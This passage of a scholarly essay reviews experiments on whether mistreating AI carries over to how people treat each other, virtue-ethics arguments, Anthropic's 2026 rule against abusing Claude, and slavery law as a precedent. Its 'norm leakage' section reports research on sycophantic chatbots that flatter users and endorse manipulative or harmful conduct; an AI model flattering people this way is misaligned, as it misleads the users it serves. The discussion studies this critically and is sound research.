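Emotional spillover is closer to Kant's claim that cruelty dulls a person's feeling for others in general. Participants in Study 2 reported less compassion for a bot than for a human before the game began, and made less effort to see things from its side. Adjusting for this moved the odds ratio from 0.74 to 0.82, so reduced empathy may account for part of the effect. But this was empathy for the first partner, and to test Kant's claim the researchers would have needed to compare how much empathy participants felt for the second partner.

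The results also don't fit the cruel habits argument's prediction that bad conduct towards the machine does the damage. Harrell and Traeger's estimates hold constant how often each participant cooperated in the first game, and having had a machine for a partner was still enough to produce a gap between people who had treated their first partners equally well.

### Letting wrongdoers off

Rudeness learned from machines may have no effect on social norms if other people object to it, which makes experiments on punishment especially relevant. *AI-induced indifference* (Zhang, Kyung and colleagues, 2024) reports four experiments, with 2,425 participants in all, on people who had just received an unfair share of something. Participants were less likely to act for the benefit of others afterwards, for example by punishing a human wrongdoer, if an AI rather than a human had made the unfair decision.

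Zhang and colleagues explain the effect by arguing that people blame an AI less than a human for the same unfairness, and so feel less need to see injustice punished. Two of their experiments support this. In another experiment, which used real incentives, the effect appeared even though the unfair decision and the later choice came from different settings. Harrell and Traeger point out that no participant in this research dealt with a fair or neutral AI, so dealing with any AI at all might have had a similar effect.

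These participants were treated unfairly by an AI rather than being cruel to one, but the finding could still bear on legal status. If people overlook an AI's unfairness because they think nobody is to blame, a law that made either its owner or the AI itself clearly answerable might restore their indignation. No participant was told who would answer for the decision, so this remains a guess.

*Collaborating with LLM-based Chatbots Can Reduce Prosociality* (Pisch, Undorf and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller laboratory study in which 158 people solved a difficult language task with either a human or a chatbot. A timed association task then measured their attitudes, and dictator games, in which one player decides how to divide a sum, measured their generosity. Prosociality fell after participants worked with the chatbot, but only among those who identified as female. Pisch and colleagues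 suggest that these women lost trust in the chatbot's good intentions.

An effect found in only part of such a small sample may well be due to chance. Harrell and Traeger studied over twenty-five times as many people and found that gender did not change the effect of playing with a bot. Their task was different, so their result does not refute the smaller study, but there is little reason yet to believe that women are more susceptible.

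### A group in which the label made no difference

The clearest contrary result comes from Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*. They had groups of three humans and one program, which they labelled either human or AI, play a public goods game. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally, so a player got back only 0.375 of each token they put in, although the group gained. After each round, players saw the total but not who had given what.

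Mutzner and colleagues predicted that people would contribute less when one group member was an AI, but they found no such effect among 236 participants. Contributions depended on what the person and the rest of the group had given in the previous round. The researchers also ran a test, not planned in advance, of whether the two conditions were equivalent, which is a stronger claim than failing to find a difference. They concluded that any effect of the label on contributions was smaller than five tokens.

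Afterwards each participant played one round of the prisoner's dilemma with another member of the group. Cooperation was about as common whether or not the group had included a supposed AI. This is the result that bears on carry-over, but it is much less precise than the result for contributions. With 114 people in one condition and 122 in the other, and about half of them cooperating, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 13 percentage points. Harrell and Traeger's Study 2 implies a drop of about 7 points from a baseline of 50%. Mutzner and colleagues could easily have missed an effect of that size, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

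Both studies may also be right because they differed in how visible the AI was. Harrell and Traeger's participants faced a bot alone and saw every move it made. In the public goods game, the supposed AI was one of four players, and nobody could tell its contributions from anyone else's. Mutzner and colleagues think the label made no difference because of this anonymity and the human majority. If so, an AI system that works in the background of a team may affect people's manners less than an assistant they talk to one to one.

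### Children, voice assistants and chatbot companions

Each of these experiments lasts only a short session. Evidence on longer use is weaker in other respects, and researchers often interpret it using a theory from Guingrich and Graziano's *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* (2024), which distinguishes two kinds of carry-over. With "practice", doing something to an AI makes people do more of it to each other. With "relief", it makes them do less, as when someone rants at a chatbot and is then calmer with his family.

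Guingrich and Graziano describe a proposal by Luria and colleagues for robots that people could attack to vent their anger, including a humanlike bust that responds as if in pain when someone throws knives at it. They are sceptical, because research on venting suggests that it tends to leave people as aggressive as before or more so. They expect behaviour towards machines to serve more often as practice for behaviour towards people than as a release for anger. They also expect this effect to grow stronger as people come to see the machine as having a mind like their own, because people then use the same mental model of another mind that they use with humans.

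Interacting with machines can improve how people treat each other as well as worsen it, but being helped by a machine may not always make people more generous. In an experiment by Velez and colleagues (2019), summarised by Guingrich and Graziano, 184 people played a video game with a helpful partner and then decided how much to give a stranger. After being helped, people who thought the partner was human gave more, while those who thought it was a computer gave less. Harrell and Traeger later found that cooperative bots encouraged cooperation, so the evidence conflicts.

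The most vivid evidence on children comes from Garg and Sengupta (2020), who followed 18 families with voice assistants for an average of 58 weeks, interviewing them and listening to recordings of how they spoke to the device. Garg and Sengupta concluded, as Guingrich and Graziano report, that the aggressive tone of children's loud commands often carried over into conversations with friends and family. One parent said that their son shouted when ignored because he had found that shouting worked on Google. A child can learn this habit by repeating what gets results, without thinking that the device has feelings.

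But there was no comparison group of children without assistants, and children shouted when ignored long before assistants existed. In a more controlled test by Hiniker and colleagues (2021), children learned to say a made-up word to make a talking agent speed up. Most later tried the word on a parent, often as a joke, but few tried it on a researcher they barely knew. This suggests children can pick up habits from a machine and still judge where to use them. A survey of adults by Burton and Gaskin (2019) found no link between how politely people spoke to digital assistants and how politely they treated others. Manufacturers responded to parents before this evidence was available. Amazon and Google added optional features that encourage users to say please and thank you, according to BBC Science Focus' *Robots are already with us*.

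Guingrich and Graziano later tested longer use in a randomised trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025). They assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play word games, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Overall, chatting with Replika had no significant effect on participants' social health or relationships. People who wanted more social contact at the start tended to anthropomorphise the chatbot more, and those who anthropomorphised it more reported a greater impact on their dealings with family and friends.

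That pattern fits the theory but supports it only weakly. Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned who used the chatbot, but not how human it seemed to them, so people inclined to see minds in machines may also be inclined to report that things affect them. Participants rated the chatbot's effect on a scale from harmful to helpful, but the main measure of impact counted only how far each answer lay from the neutral midpoint. Someone who reported harm could therefore get the same score as someone who reported an equal benefit. Participants also reported on their own social lives, whereas the moral-spillover argument concerns how they treated other people.

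In 2026, Che, Fan and Meng registered a trial, *Spillover of Empathy*, that would measure behaviour instead. They planned to have 450 to 600 people talk for ten minutes with a chatbot that was more empathetic, less empathetic or limited to a neutral topic. Participants would then say how many minutes, up to 15, they were willing to spend helping a stranger. The researchers expected to finish in early September 2026, and had published no results when they last updated the registration in May. A null result would be hard to interpret, because they calculated that the trial could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.28 to 0.32 standard deviations, which is more than Tey and colleagues found.

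| Study | What the researchers varied | What they then measured | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tey and colleagues | Whether they called the same model an AI or a human | Rating of a stranger's caption | 1,261 recruited | Lower ratings after the "AI" (d = 0.24; 0.21 when private) |
| Harrell and Traeger, Study 1 | Whether they called the partner a bot or a human, and its strategy | Cooperation with a new human | 2,053 | Less cooperation after a "bot" (odds ratio 0.48) |
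| Harrell and Traeger, Study 2 | The same, with new partners paired regardless of condition | Cooperation with a new human | 2,118 | Less cooperation after a "bot" (odds ratio 0.74) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Whether an AI or a human made an unfair decision | Acts that benefit others, such as punishing a wrongdoer | 2,425 | Fewer such acts after an unfair AI |
| Pisch and colleagues | Whether a chatbot or a human helped with a task | Attitudes and generosity | 158 | Lower prosociality among women only |
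| Mutzner and colleagues | Whether they called one of four players an AI or a human | Contributions, then one prisoner's dilemma | 236 | No detectable difference |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games for 21 days | Self-reported social health and relationships | 183 | No significant overall effect |

### Norm leakage

*Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes how small effects after a few minutes could matter to a society. It defines "norm leakage" as people carrying communicative habits they acquire with AI into how they talk to and judge other people. A chatbot answers at once, rarely objects and never needs an apology, so even users who are not cruel learn that blunt orders work, and in time they may come to expect the same service from colleagues.

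Gu and colleagues think that sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree, makes leakage worse. They cite research on eleven AI models, which approved of users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described manipulative or harmful behaviour. After a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, participants were less willing to take responsibility for a quarrel and put it right. Participants also preferred the sycophantic chatbots, which gives companies a reason to keep building them that way.

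The proposal is plausible, but its central claim is still untested. In introducing it, Gu and colleagues write that participants in a study by Tey and colleagues "subsequently adopted more demanding communication styles" after working with an AI. Those participants sent the demanding messages to the AI, and their behaviour towards another human consisted of rating a caption. The other evidence Gu and colleagues review concerns cooperation, punishment and, in work by Kim and McGill, how human other people seem. None of these experiments measured whether people who were curt with a chatbot then became curt in conversation with a person.

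Gu and colleagues say that nobody knows how long these effects last or how large they are outside the laboratory. A four-week study linked heavier chatbot use with less socialising, but it had no group that went without AI, so it cannot show which caused which. Some users practise patience with chatbots, and some may be curt with machines but not with people, especially when the relationship matters to them. Messaging apps had also made people's writing shorter and more direct before chatbots became popular, so researchers could mistakenly attribute that trend to AI.

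Their remedy is to change how AI assistants behave. An assistant could answer an insult calmly but firmly, decline to flatter, and make clear when it is handing the user over to a human. Guingrich and Graziano prefer a similar approach, and think a law against abusing chatbots would be politically hopeless. AI would remain property under either remedy.

### The precedent of violent video games

Sweeney used violent video games to cast doubt on the claim that behaviour towards robots carries over to people. Psychologists have spent decades studying whether violence in such games carries over, and the history of that research shows how hard it is to settle a dispute about small effects.

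Anderson and colleagues (2010) combined studies with more than 130,000 participants and found a correlation of about 0.19 between playing violent games and behaving aggressively, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Ferguson (2015) combined 101 studies of children and adolescents and found a correlation of about 0.06, which he thought too small to matter. Prescott, Sargent and Hull (2018) combined 24 studies that followed young people over time and found that violent gaming predicted later physical aggression, with a coefficient of about 0.1 after adjusting for their initial aggression.

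Tey and colleagues' d of 0.24 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.12, in the middle of this range. In the terms used earlier, Anderson's figure means a 61% chance that a random member of the more exposed group scores higher, and Ferguson's means a 53% chance. People should therefore take the caption experiment about as seriously as they take the research on violent games, unless they have a reason to treat AI differently.

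The two camps disagreed about the quality of the evidence as well as the size of the effect. Laboratory studies often measured aggression by how loud a blast of noise a participant gave an opponent, and it is doubtful how well that predicts physical violence. Journals also tend to publish positive findings. Hilgard, Engelhardt and Rouder reanalysed Anderson's data in 2017 and concluded that this bias had inflated the short-term effects seen in experiments. Research on AI has started better in this respect, since Tey and colleagues, Harrell and Traeger, and Mutzner and colleagues all registered their plans in advance. But some of this research measures how participants rate a caption, which is even further from mistreating someone than giving them a blast of noise.

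Habits may transfer more easily from chatbots than from games, because users give a chatbot the same kinds of orders they might give a junior colleague. The habit they transfer would then be impatience rather than violence.

### The missing experiment

The two-stage experiments vary whether people think their partner is an AI, whereas the moral-spillover argument concerns how a society classes AI that everyone knows to be AI. No participant in these studies learned that the chatbot was their property or that it had rights. Harrell and Traeger's bots would presumably have had the same effect whoever owned them. If merely dealing with a machine makes people less cooperative, making machines legal persons might change nothing, and using them less might be the only remedy.

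To test the argument, researchers would have to give everyone the same assistant and vary its status. One group would own it and could sell, reset or delete it at will. A second would use it under an agreement that gave it some of the protections of a legal person. A trustee could object on its behalf, and participants would need the trustee's consent to delete it. The agreement should be real, because people may disregard a status they know is pretend. For comparison, a third group would hear nothing about the assistant's status, and a fourth would do the same tasks without any conversational AI.

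The experiment would also need to separate the effect of status from that of permission, since owners might behave worse simply because nothing stops them. Half the people in each of the first two groups should therefore have an assistant that ends the conversation when they abuse it, and half should have one that continues regardless. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes an experiment that separated two causes in this way. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) had people play with a human or a bot and gave them either true or false information about which it was. The bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but lost this advantage when players knew they were bots. If, in the proposed experiment, ending abusive conversations improved people's manners and the assistant's legal status made no difference, a design rule would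 achieve the improvement expected from personhood.

The conversation records would test the argument's first premise by showing whether owners treat the assistant worse. To test the later premises, the researchers would need to observe participants dealing with real people who did not know which group each participant was in. For example, they could arrange a call with a customer service worker and have independent listeners score how demanding and how considerate each caller was. They should repeat this over several months and again after taking the assistant away. Shirado and colleagues (2023) did something similar on a small scale when they tracked how drivers of remote-controlled vehicles treated each other after automatic steering and braking assistance was switched off.

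The same experiment could test the opposite prediction, made by the dilution argument, that the group whose assistant had a trustee would become less considerate towards humans or more willing to put an AI's interests before a human's. A study that looked only for harm done by ownership would miss this effect.

An experiment on whether an AI assistant's status as property or as a person changes how its users treat people would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.24 standard deviations, the effect of calling a partner an AI, researchers need about 270 people in each of two groups. If the effect of status is half as big, which is quite possible, they need nearly 1,100 in each. Even an experiment of that size would test only carry-over in individuals. To study norms, researchers would have to assign whole schools or workplaces to one status or the other and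 observe how people there treated colleagues or classmates who had never used the assistant.

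## Cruelty to machines as a fault of character, and rules against it

Cruelty to a machine might be wrong even if it never affects how anyone treats a person or an animal. Philosophers who think so usually draw on virtue ethics, a tradition going back to Aristotle that judges conduct by the character it expresses. Supporters of the cruel habits argument are concerned instead with how the person will act afterwards.

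Sparrow (2020) begins *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots* with the Boston Dynamics employee who kicked the robot dog Spot. Not everyone thinks the kick was cruel, so Sparrow adds three imaginary cases. In one, a man beats a lifelike robot dog that flinches and cries out. He grows angrier until he "kills" it with a baseball bat. In another, a man is always polite to his white robot butler but swears at his black one and sometimes beats it viciously. In the last, someone builds a robot that looks like a former partner, then sexually assaults it.

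Sparrow expects most people to condemn all three men, although no robot suffers and nobody damages anyone else's property. He could explain this with the cruel habits argument, and he does think that what people enjoy in fantasy probably influences what they do. He points out that advertisers spend a great deal of money on that assumption. But scholars have long disagreed about the effects of violent media, and the two camps rarely persuade each other, so an argument that relies on such effects will mostly convince people who already agree with it.

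He therefore looks for a reason that does not depend on a prediction. Virtues and vices consist partly of thoughts, feelings and fantasies. Only a cruel person would take pleasure in "torturing" a robot, and that pleasure is a fault in itself. A man who spent the rest of his life alone on an island with his robot dog would still deserve criticism for tormenting it.

The butlers are Sparrow's most persuasive case. The owner treats two similar machines differently because of their colour, which is hard to explain unless he holds Black people in contempt, and that contempt is a fault even if he never shows it to a person. The case of the robot made to look like a former partner is less clear, because the robot uses a real person's likeness without her consent. People who object to fake sexual images usually think that the images wrong the woman they depict, and the former partner could make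 the same complaint about the robot. Sparrow argues that her distress would be hard to understand unless the act were already wrong. The act may already be wrong, but because it wrongs her rather than because it shows a fault in the owner's character.

On Sparrow's account, the kick that started the discussion may not have been cruel. The employee was showing that Spot could keep its balance, and nothing suggests that he enjoyed the thought of hurting it. Kant similarly distinguished experiments on animals from cruelty for sport.

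Sparrow also accepts that it is unethical to enjoy representations of unethical behaviour. Taken literally, this means that millions of people who enjoy playing gangsters in video games are acting unethically. But a player may enjoy the plot, the challenge or the freedom from ordinary rules without enjoying anyone's pain. The view is easier to accept if it covers only people who enjoy the suffering itself.

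### Why Sparrow doesn't praise kindness to robots

Sparrow admits that his judgments are lopsided. He imagines someone who pats a robot dog every day, takes it for walks and speaks to it gently, and he sees nothing admirable in this. He concludes that people can show real vice in how they treat robots, but not real virtue. He had not tested how many people agree, although audiences at his talks often seemed to.

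One of Sparrow's explanations is that people are right to be more suspicious of apparent virtue than of apparent vice. There are more ways to be vicious than virtuous, and overlooking a vice harms a community more than failing to praise a virtue. People also judge failed attempts to harm differently from failed attempts to help. An attempted murder is nearly as bad as a murder, even if the would-be killer is hopelessly incompetent. Someone whose attempt to help was never likely to work gets much less credit, because such a poor choice of means makes people doubt that he really wanted to help. Neither cruelty nor kindness affects a robot, but in his view the cruelty still expresses a cruel disposition, while the kindness is much less clearly kindness.

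The comparison with attempted murder works only if the abuser thinks he might succeed. A man who shoots a scarecrow has attempted murder only if he thinks it is his neighbour. Most people who abuse a robot know it is a machine, so to call them cruel, Sparrow has to rely instead on the claim that they enjoy the idea of suffering. That may be true of the man with the baseball bat, but it is much less likely to be true of someone who swears at a voice assistant.

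Sparrow concedes that suspicion of virtue explains why kindness to robots earns less praise, but not why it earns none. To explain that, he turns to Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, which means understanding what makes a life good and how to act on that knowledge in a particular situation. This includes knowing how the world works. Kindness aims at another's welfare, and a wise person knows that a robot has no welfare to improve, so patting it cannot be kindness. Cruelty doesn't require wisdom, so people can be vicious even when they get the facts wrong.

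Sparrow allows two exceptions. Someone who winces at a kick to a robot dog may be reacting to the real dog it resembles, and this can show a kind disposition. Someone who reasonably mistakes a robot for an animal or a person may also be truly kind to it. In 2020 he thought engineers were a long way from building robots that could cause such a mistake for more than a moment, but text can sustain it for longer. In their caption experiment, Tey and colleagues told some participants that GPT-4 was a person, and any warmth those participants showed it would seem to qualify as kindness under the second exception.

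The appeal to practical wisdom also depends on being sure that the machine feels nothing. A person who doesn't torment a language model because she thinks it unlikely but possible that it can suffer does not misunderstand the world. She is like a walker who steps around a beetle without knowing whether beetles feel pain. Other people are kind to machines for the sake of humans, such as a mother who knows what a smart speaker is but thanks it so that her daughter will learn to say thank you. Sparrow could answer that the mother is really being kind to her daughter. That seems right, but it would mean that people can show virtue through how they treat a machine.

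Sparrow leaves open whether someone could become kinder by practising on a robot. He says that if habits of kindness do carry over, there is a case for designing robots that encourage them, even if patting the robot deserves no praise.

In *Sympathy for Dolores* (2019), Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald deny that robots have dignity or rights. They argue that people should still give robots moral consideration, because relationships with them offer people chances to cultivate virtues as well as vices. But cultivating a virtue means changing over time, so their argument depends on how dealing with robots affects people, the kind of question Sparrow wanted to avoid.

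Sparrow cites Coeckelbergh's 2007 article on violent computer games as a similar argument, but Coeckelbergh later objected that virtue ethicists focus too much on individuals. His *How to Use Virtue Ethics for Thinking About the Moral Standing of Social Robots* (2021) treats virtue as something people acquire and perform through bodily habits and shared practices. On this account, the meaning of kicking a robot depends partly on what the kicker's colleagues and audience treat as normal. This brings virtue ethics closer to the moral-spillover argument's concern with norms, but also makes the view harder to defend without evidence about how such practices shape people.

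### How observers judge someone who harms a robot

Ordinary people judge a person's character by how he treats a robot. *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* (Wieringa, Müller and colleagues, 2024) reports two online experiments, with 429 and 677 participants, who read about a Dr Richardson and a robot called George. In one version he often oiled George's circuits, and in the other he often stabbed a scalpel into its sensors. Participants judged him less prosocial, meaning less inclined to help others, when he stabbed the robot.

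This result doesn't test Sparrow's asymmetry, because there was no version in which Dr Richardson left George alone. Participants may have blamed him for the stabbing, given him credit for the oiling, or both. In the first experiment, he stabbed George out of envy of its creator, so participants may have been judging his spite towards a colleague. The second experiment removed this problem by making him the creator, who hurt George because he was bored with maintaining it. But the story made clear that he knew his actions harmed George, which may have encouraged participants to think of George as a victim.

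Participants rated George as more capable of feeling pain when Dr Richardson stabbed it than when he oiled it, so part of their disapproval may have been on the robot's behalf. But once the researchers accounted for perceived pain, participants attributed less of a mind to the harmed robot than to the unharmed one. The paper's title therefore says that people both anthropomorphise and dehumanise a robot when someone harms it on purpose.

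Observers could be wrong about Dr Richardson, since nobody measured whether people who harm robots are less helpful. Their opinion may still affect norms. If people already think less of someone who abuses a robot, he may avoid doing it in front of others, which is one way a society could limit carry-over without passing a law.

### From criticism to prohibition

A fault of character is a reason to criticise someone but a poor reason to punish them. Envy is also a vice, but legislators do not regulate it until an envious person does something that affects others. A ban on cruelty to machines therefore needs a further reason, such as later harm to people, offence to onlookers or harm to the machine itself. Each of these reasons would support a different rule.

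In *Should Violence Against Robots be Banned?* (2022), the legal scholar Kamil Mamak appeals to public morality to argue for a ban on violence against robots in public. Many countries already restrict nakedness, swearing or drinking in public without forbidding them at home. He thinks legislators could add violence against robots to these restrictions fairly soon, because they wouldn't first have to decide whether robots matter morally.

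Mamak's proposal doesn't need evidence of carry-over, because evidence that seeing abuse upsets people supports it more directly. Wieringa and colleagues cite a study in which people who watched a video of someone "torturing" a robotic dinosaur became angry with the torturer. But a reason based on what the public sees cannot justify a rule about what people do at home, so the man with the baseball bat could continue in his garage. The ban would also do little about the abuse of chatbots, most of which takes place in private, or about the screaming parents who worried David Levy.

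The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI, a set of voluntary principles that the Université de Montréal launched in 2018, states that AI development should not encourage cruelty towards robots that look or act like humans or animals. The clause falls under the principle of solidarity, which concerns the bonds between people, so it is probably meant to protect human relationships more than the robots' welfare. It would count against the humanlike bust that Luria and colleagues proposed for venting anger. The clause addresses developers and does not cover an owner who attacks an ordinary robot that was not designed for that purpose.

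### Anthropic's rule

On 8 October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced measures against abusive behaviour towards its models, among other changes that take effect on 12 November (*2026 Usage Policy update*, 2026). Its *Usage Policy* forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". This is the last item in a list that also forbids harassing people, celebrating their suffering or glorifying cruelty to animals.

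Anthropic intends the rule only for extreme cases, where users repeatedly act cruelly "with no discernible purpose", according to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*. The rule does not cover ordinary frustration, pushback, dark themes in creative work, or testing and research. The company has not published a full definition of abuse. Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude* quotes Anthropic saying that Claude's ability to end conversations "will remain the primary enforcement mechanism". The policy also allows the company to warn users who break any of its rules, or to limit or end their access.

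Anthropic does not explain the clause where it appears. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic bans sustained abuse of Claude AI models*, citing the Anadolu news agency, reports that the company described the rule as part of its research into AI welfare, which concerns the possibility that AI systems have interests of their own. Anthropic did give that reason in August 2025, when it first let two models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, end abusive conversations. Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* quotes a statement in which the company called itself "highly uncertain" about Claude's moral status but wanted to take low-cost steps in case the welfare of models is possible. That reason concerns Claude, not how users treat each other, so it does not support the moral-spillover argument.

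The rule would in any case be poorly suited to preventing carry-over, because the habits most likely to spread are the ones people practise every day, such as giving blunt orders or snapping at an assistant that has made a mistake, and Anthropic exempts ordinary frustration. The rule fits Sparrow's argument better, because a ban on cruelty with no purpose applies to people who are cruel for the sake of it but not to testers or novelists. It fits the welfare reason less well, because if a model could suffer, a careless experiment might hurt it as much as a sadist would. For the same reason, scientists who experiment on animals usually have to justify the harm and keep it to a minimum.

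The rule also bears on the premise that treating AI systems as property permits abuse. Claude's users do not own it, so Anthropic can forbid abuse by contract without a change in the law. Engadget's *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* (2026) links the timing of the rule to a viral project called an "AI torture chamber", though Anthropic did not mention it. Someone had used the idea of what researchers called a "pain axis" in AI models to torment chatbots, which produced desperate-sounding pleas. A company's usage policy can't stop people from doing this to models it doesn't control, such as freely available ones that people run on their own computers.

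### Protecting machines before women and minorities

Some reactions were mocking. A typical headline, from The A.V. Club, was *Anthropic updates policies to outlaw "abusing" its imaginary friends*. Protos complained that Anthropic cannot say whether Claude is a person but will enforce politeness on its behalf. The exceptions, however, leave plenty of room for rudeness. A month earlier, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, had objected to Anthropic's wider approach, which he said trains Claude to think it may be conscious.

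The journalist Kat Tenbarge made a more serious objection. Engadget quotes her as saying that big technology companies will "moderate violence against AI before they ever moderate violence against women and minorities".

This is wrong as a description of Anthropic's written rules, because the same policy forbids users to harass people, discriminate against them by race or gender, or make sexual images of them without their consent. But Tenbarge was talking about what the industry moderates, and written rules protect people only if someone enforces them. Claude can end an abusive conversation immediately, while a woman who receives threats written with an AI tool may have to report them and wait for a company to act.

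The objection's force depends on why a company protects its models. If it does so for their sake, Tenbarge can fairly ask why beings that may not be able to suffer get quicker protection than people who certainly can. A supporter of the cruel habits argument can answer that protecting machines also protects women. Many voice assistants sound female, and a man who gets used to abusing one might treat women worse. That answer needs evidence that abusing machines leads people to treat others worse, which the experiments so far do not provide, and it is not the reason Anthropic has given.

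### Three remedies that leave the machine as property

If carry-over turns out to be large enough to justify action, legislators and manufacturers could protect the machine, make it less humanlike, or design it to set limits on abuse.

A law modelled on those against animal cruelty, a public order offence like Mamak's and a contract like Anthropic's all protect the machine by restricting what people may do to it. The owner can still sell it or switch it off. The main difficulty is privacy. Habits form at home, where officials could enforce a rule only by monitoring how people speak to their own devices. A company that already monitors conversations can enforce its rules more easily, but some users will dislike having their manners monitored.

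Making machines less humanlike is an alternative to punishing people for how they respond to the resemblance. If a manufacturer gave all its robot butlers the same plain grey casing, the racist owner in Sparrow's example would have no colour to discriminate by. Flattery's principle of minimising sentient appearance would make machines less humanlike, and regulators could apply it through ordinary product standards.

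A plainer design may achieve less than he hopes. Wieringa and colleagues told some participants that George could detect and show emotions and others that it could not. In a pretest with 75 people, George's average rating for capacity to feel was 3.25 on a seven-point scale with the first description and 1.48 with the second. But the researchers found no evidence that the descriptions changed how much the stabbing increased George's perceived capacity for pain. A plainer design would also not prevent the kind of carry-over that Harrell and Traeger found, since their bots did nothing humanlike.

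When a machine sets limits, users gain less by abusing it. A device that ignored shouted commands would not have taught the boy in Garg and Sengupta's study that shouting works. Gu and colleagues similarly recommend calm but firm replies to insults, to prevent norm leakage.

Claude's ability to end conversations is a stronger version of the same remedy. According to Yeni Şafak, Anthropic instructed its models to use it only as a last resort, after attempts to redirect the conversation had failed. That makes sense if the aim is to spare the model extreme abuse with little inconvenience to users. If the aim were to improve users' manners, a mild response to everyday rudeness would probably do more, because it would reach far more people. A mild response could also backfire, since a user who feels lectured by a machine may become ruder.

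None of these remedies requires legislators to make the machine a legal person. A cruelty law binds owners and users, a product standard binds manufacturers, and a chatbot can end a conversation because its maker built in that feature, without having a legal right to do so. If the machine were a legal person, a guardian could, for example, sue an abusive owner on its behalf, which could matter a great deal to a machine with interests. As a remedy for spillover, personhood would be worth adding only if people treated each other better when the machine was a legal person than when it was property with the same protections.

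## People held as property and the effects on slaveholding societies

Slaveholding societies treated human beings as legal property, the status AI systems have now. Critics argued for centuries that this harmed the owners and their society as well as the enslaved, and researchers have since looked for lasting effects. Their evidence bears on two premises of the moral-spillover argument: that property status permits abuse, and that the abuse eventually changes a society's norms or law.

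### Persons and things at the same time

The Roman jurist Gaius, who wrote a textbook for law students in about AD 160, divided the law into persons, things and actions, and put slaves under both persons and things. In his first book, he divided all persons into free people and slaves. In his second, he listed slaves with oxen, horses, mules and donkeys among the things whose full ownership passed only by a formal act.

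The Roman jurist Gaius classes slaves as both persons and property and does not treat this as a contradiction. By "person" he means a human being, not a holder of rights. Unlike an ox, a slave could commit a crime, run a shop for his master or become free, but his master could sell him as he could an ox. Gaius also reports that the emperor Antoninus forbade masters to kill their slaves without cause and forced some cruel masters to sell theirs. He compares these limits to the rule that stops a spendthrift from managing his own estate. Roman lawmakers could therefore restrict cruelty while still treating slaves as property.

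English colonists brought no law of slavery with them, so Virginia's assembly built one statute by statute. At first it was unclear whether children whom Englishmen had fathered with Black women were enslaved or free. Under English law, a child normally took its father's status, which would have made many of these children free. In December 1662 the assembly passed an act, which Encyclopedia Virginia reproduces as *Negro womens children to serve according to the condition of the mother*, making children "bond or free only according to the condition of the mother". A planter who fathered a child with a woman he enslaved therefore owned the child and could sell him or her.

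In 1705 the General Assembly reclassified slaves as real estate. Under *An Act declaring the Negro, Mulatto, and Indian Slave this Dominion, to be real Estate*, they would pass to heirs and widows in the same way as land. This helped to keep estates intact when an owner died, but it would have been awkward for merchants and lenders, so the assembly made exceptions for them. According to Enduring Connections' *Record #120 from Laws and Legislation Related to Slavery and Free Blacks*, slaves whom a merchant had not yet sold remained personal property, creditors could seize slaves like any other movable goods, and sellers did not have to record a sale as they would a sale of land. In 1727 the General Assembly complained that contradictory judgments about the act had drawn many people into lawsuits, but still called it "very beneficial" for preserving estates.

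Virginia's lawmakers treated enslaved people as responsible persons when punishing them, and as property when compensating or excusing their owners. In 1705, the assembly collected its older laws on servants and slaves and added new ones in *An act concerning Servants and Slaves*, reproduced by Encyclopedia Virginia. Under this act, when a court put an enslaved person to death for a crime, the public paid the owner for the lost property. An act of 1669 used the property category to excuse killing. If a slave died while his master was punishing him for resistance, the master had committed no felony, because the assembly presumed that nobody would destroy his own estate out of malice.

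*The Federalist 54* (1788), probably written by James Madison under the pen name Publius, contains the most famous defence of this mixture. It supports the proposed US constitution, which would count three fifths of a state's slaves when allotting seats in the House of Representatives. Opponents objected that slaves were property in law, so they should count towards a state's taxes but not its seats. Publius imagines a southerner replying that slaves have "the mixt character of persons and of property". The southerner argues that a master can sell, confine and beat a slave at will, which classes the slave with animals. But the law also protects the slave's life and limbs, even from his master, and punishes the slave for his own violence, which makes him "a moral person". Publius admits that the reasoning is "a little strained" in places but says it reconciles him to the compromise.

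Counting enslaved people as partial persons gave slaveholding states more seats in Congress but gave the enslaved no vote. Legally recognizing someone as a person can therefore increase the power of those who control them. Opponents of personhood for AI also worry about this possibility.

The southerner's claim about life and limbs was too generous. In North Carolina, John Mann hired an enslaved woman, Lydia, from her owner. Murray, in *State v. Mann*, recounts that he whipped her for a trifling offence, then shot and badly wounded her when she tried to escape. A jury convicted Mann of assault, but in 1829 the state's supreme court overturned the verdict. Judge Thomas Ruffin reasoned that slavery existed for the owner's profit, and that nobody would willingly toil for life for someone else's benefit. Only complete authority over the slave's body could make a slave obey, he argued, so the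 master's power "must be absolute", and a slave who could appeal to a court would no longer be a slave. Ruffin added that everyone must reject this principle as a matter of moral right.

North Carolina's courts did set some limits. They punished strangers who beat other people's slaves. One opinion in *State v. Reed* (1823) denied that any law put a slave's life at his master's disposal. Ten years after *Mann*, in *State v. Hoover*, Ruffin himself held that masters must not kill their slaves, as Kodama notes in a Japanese study of his opinions.

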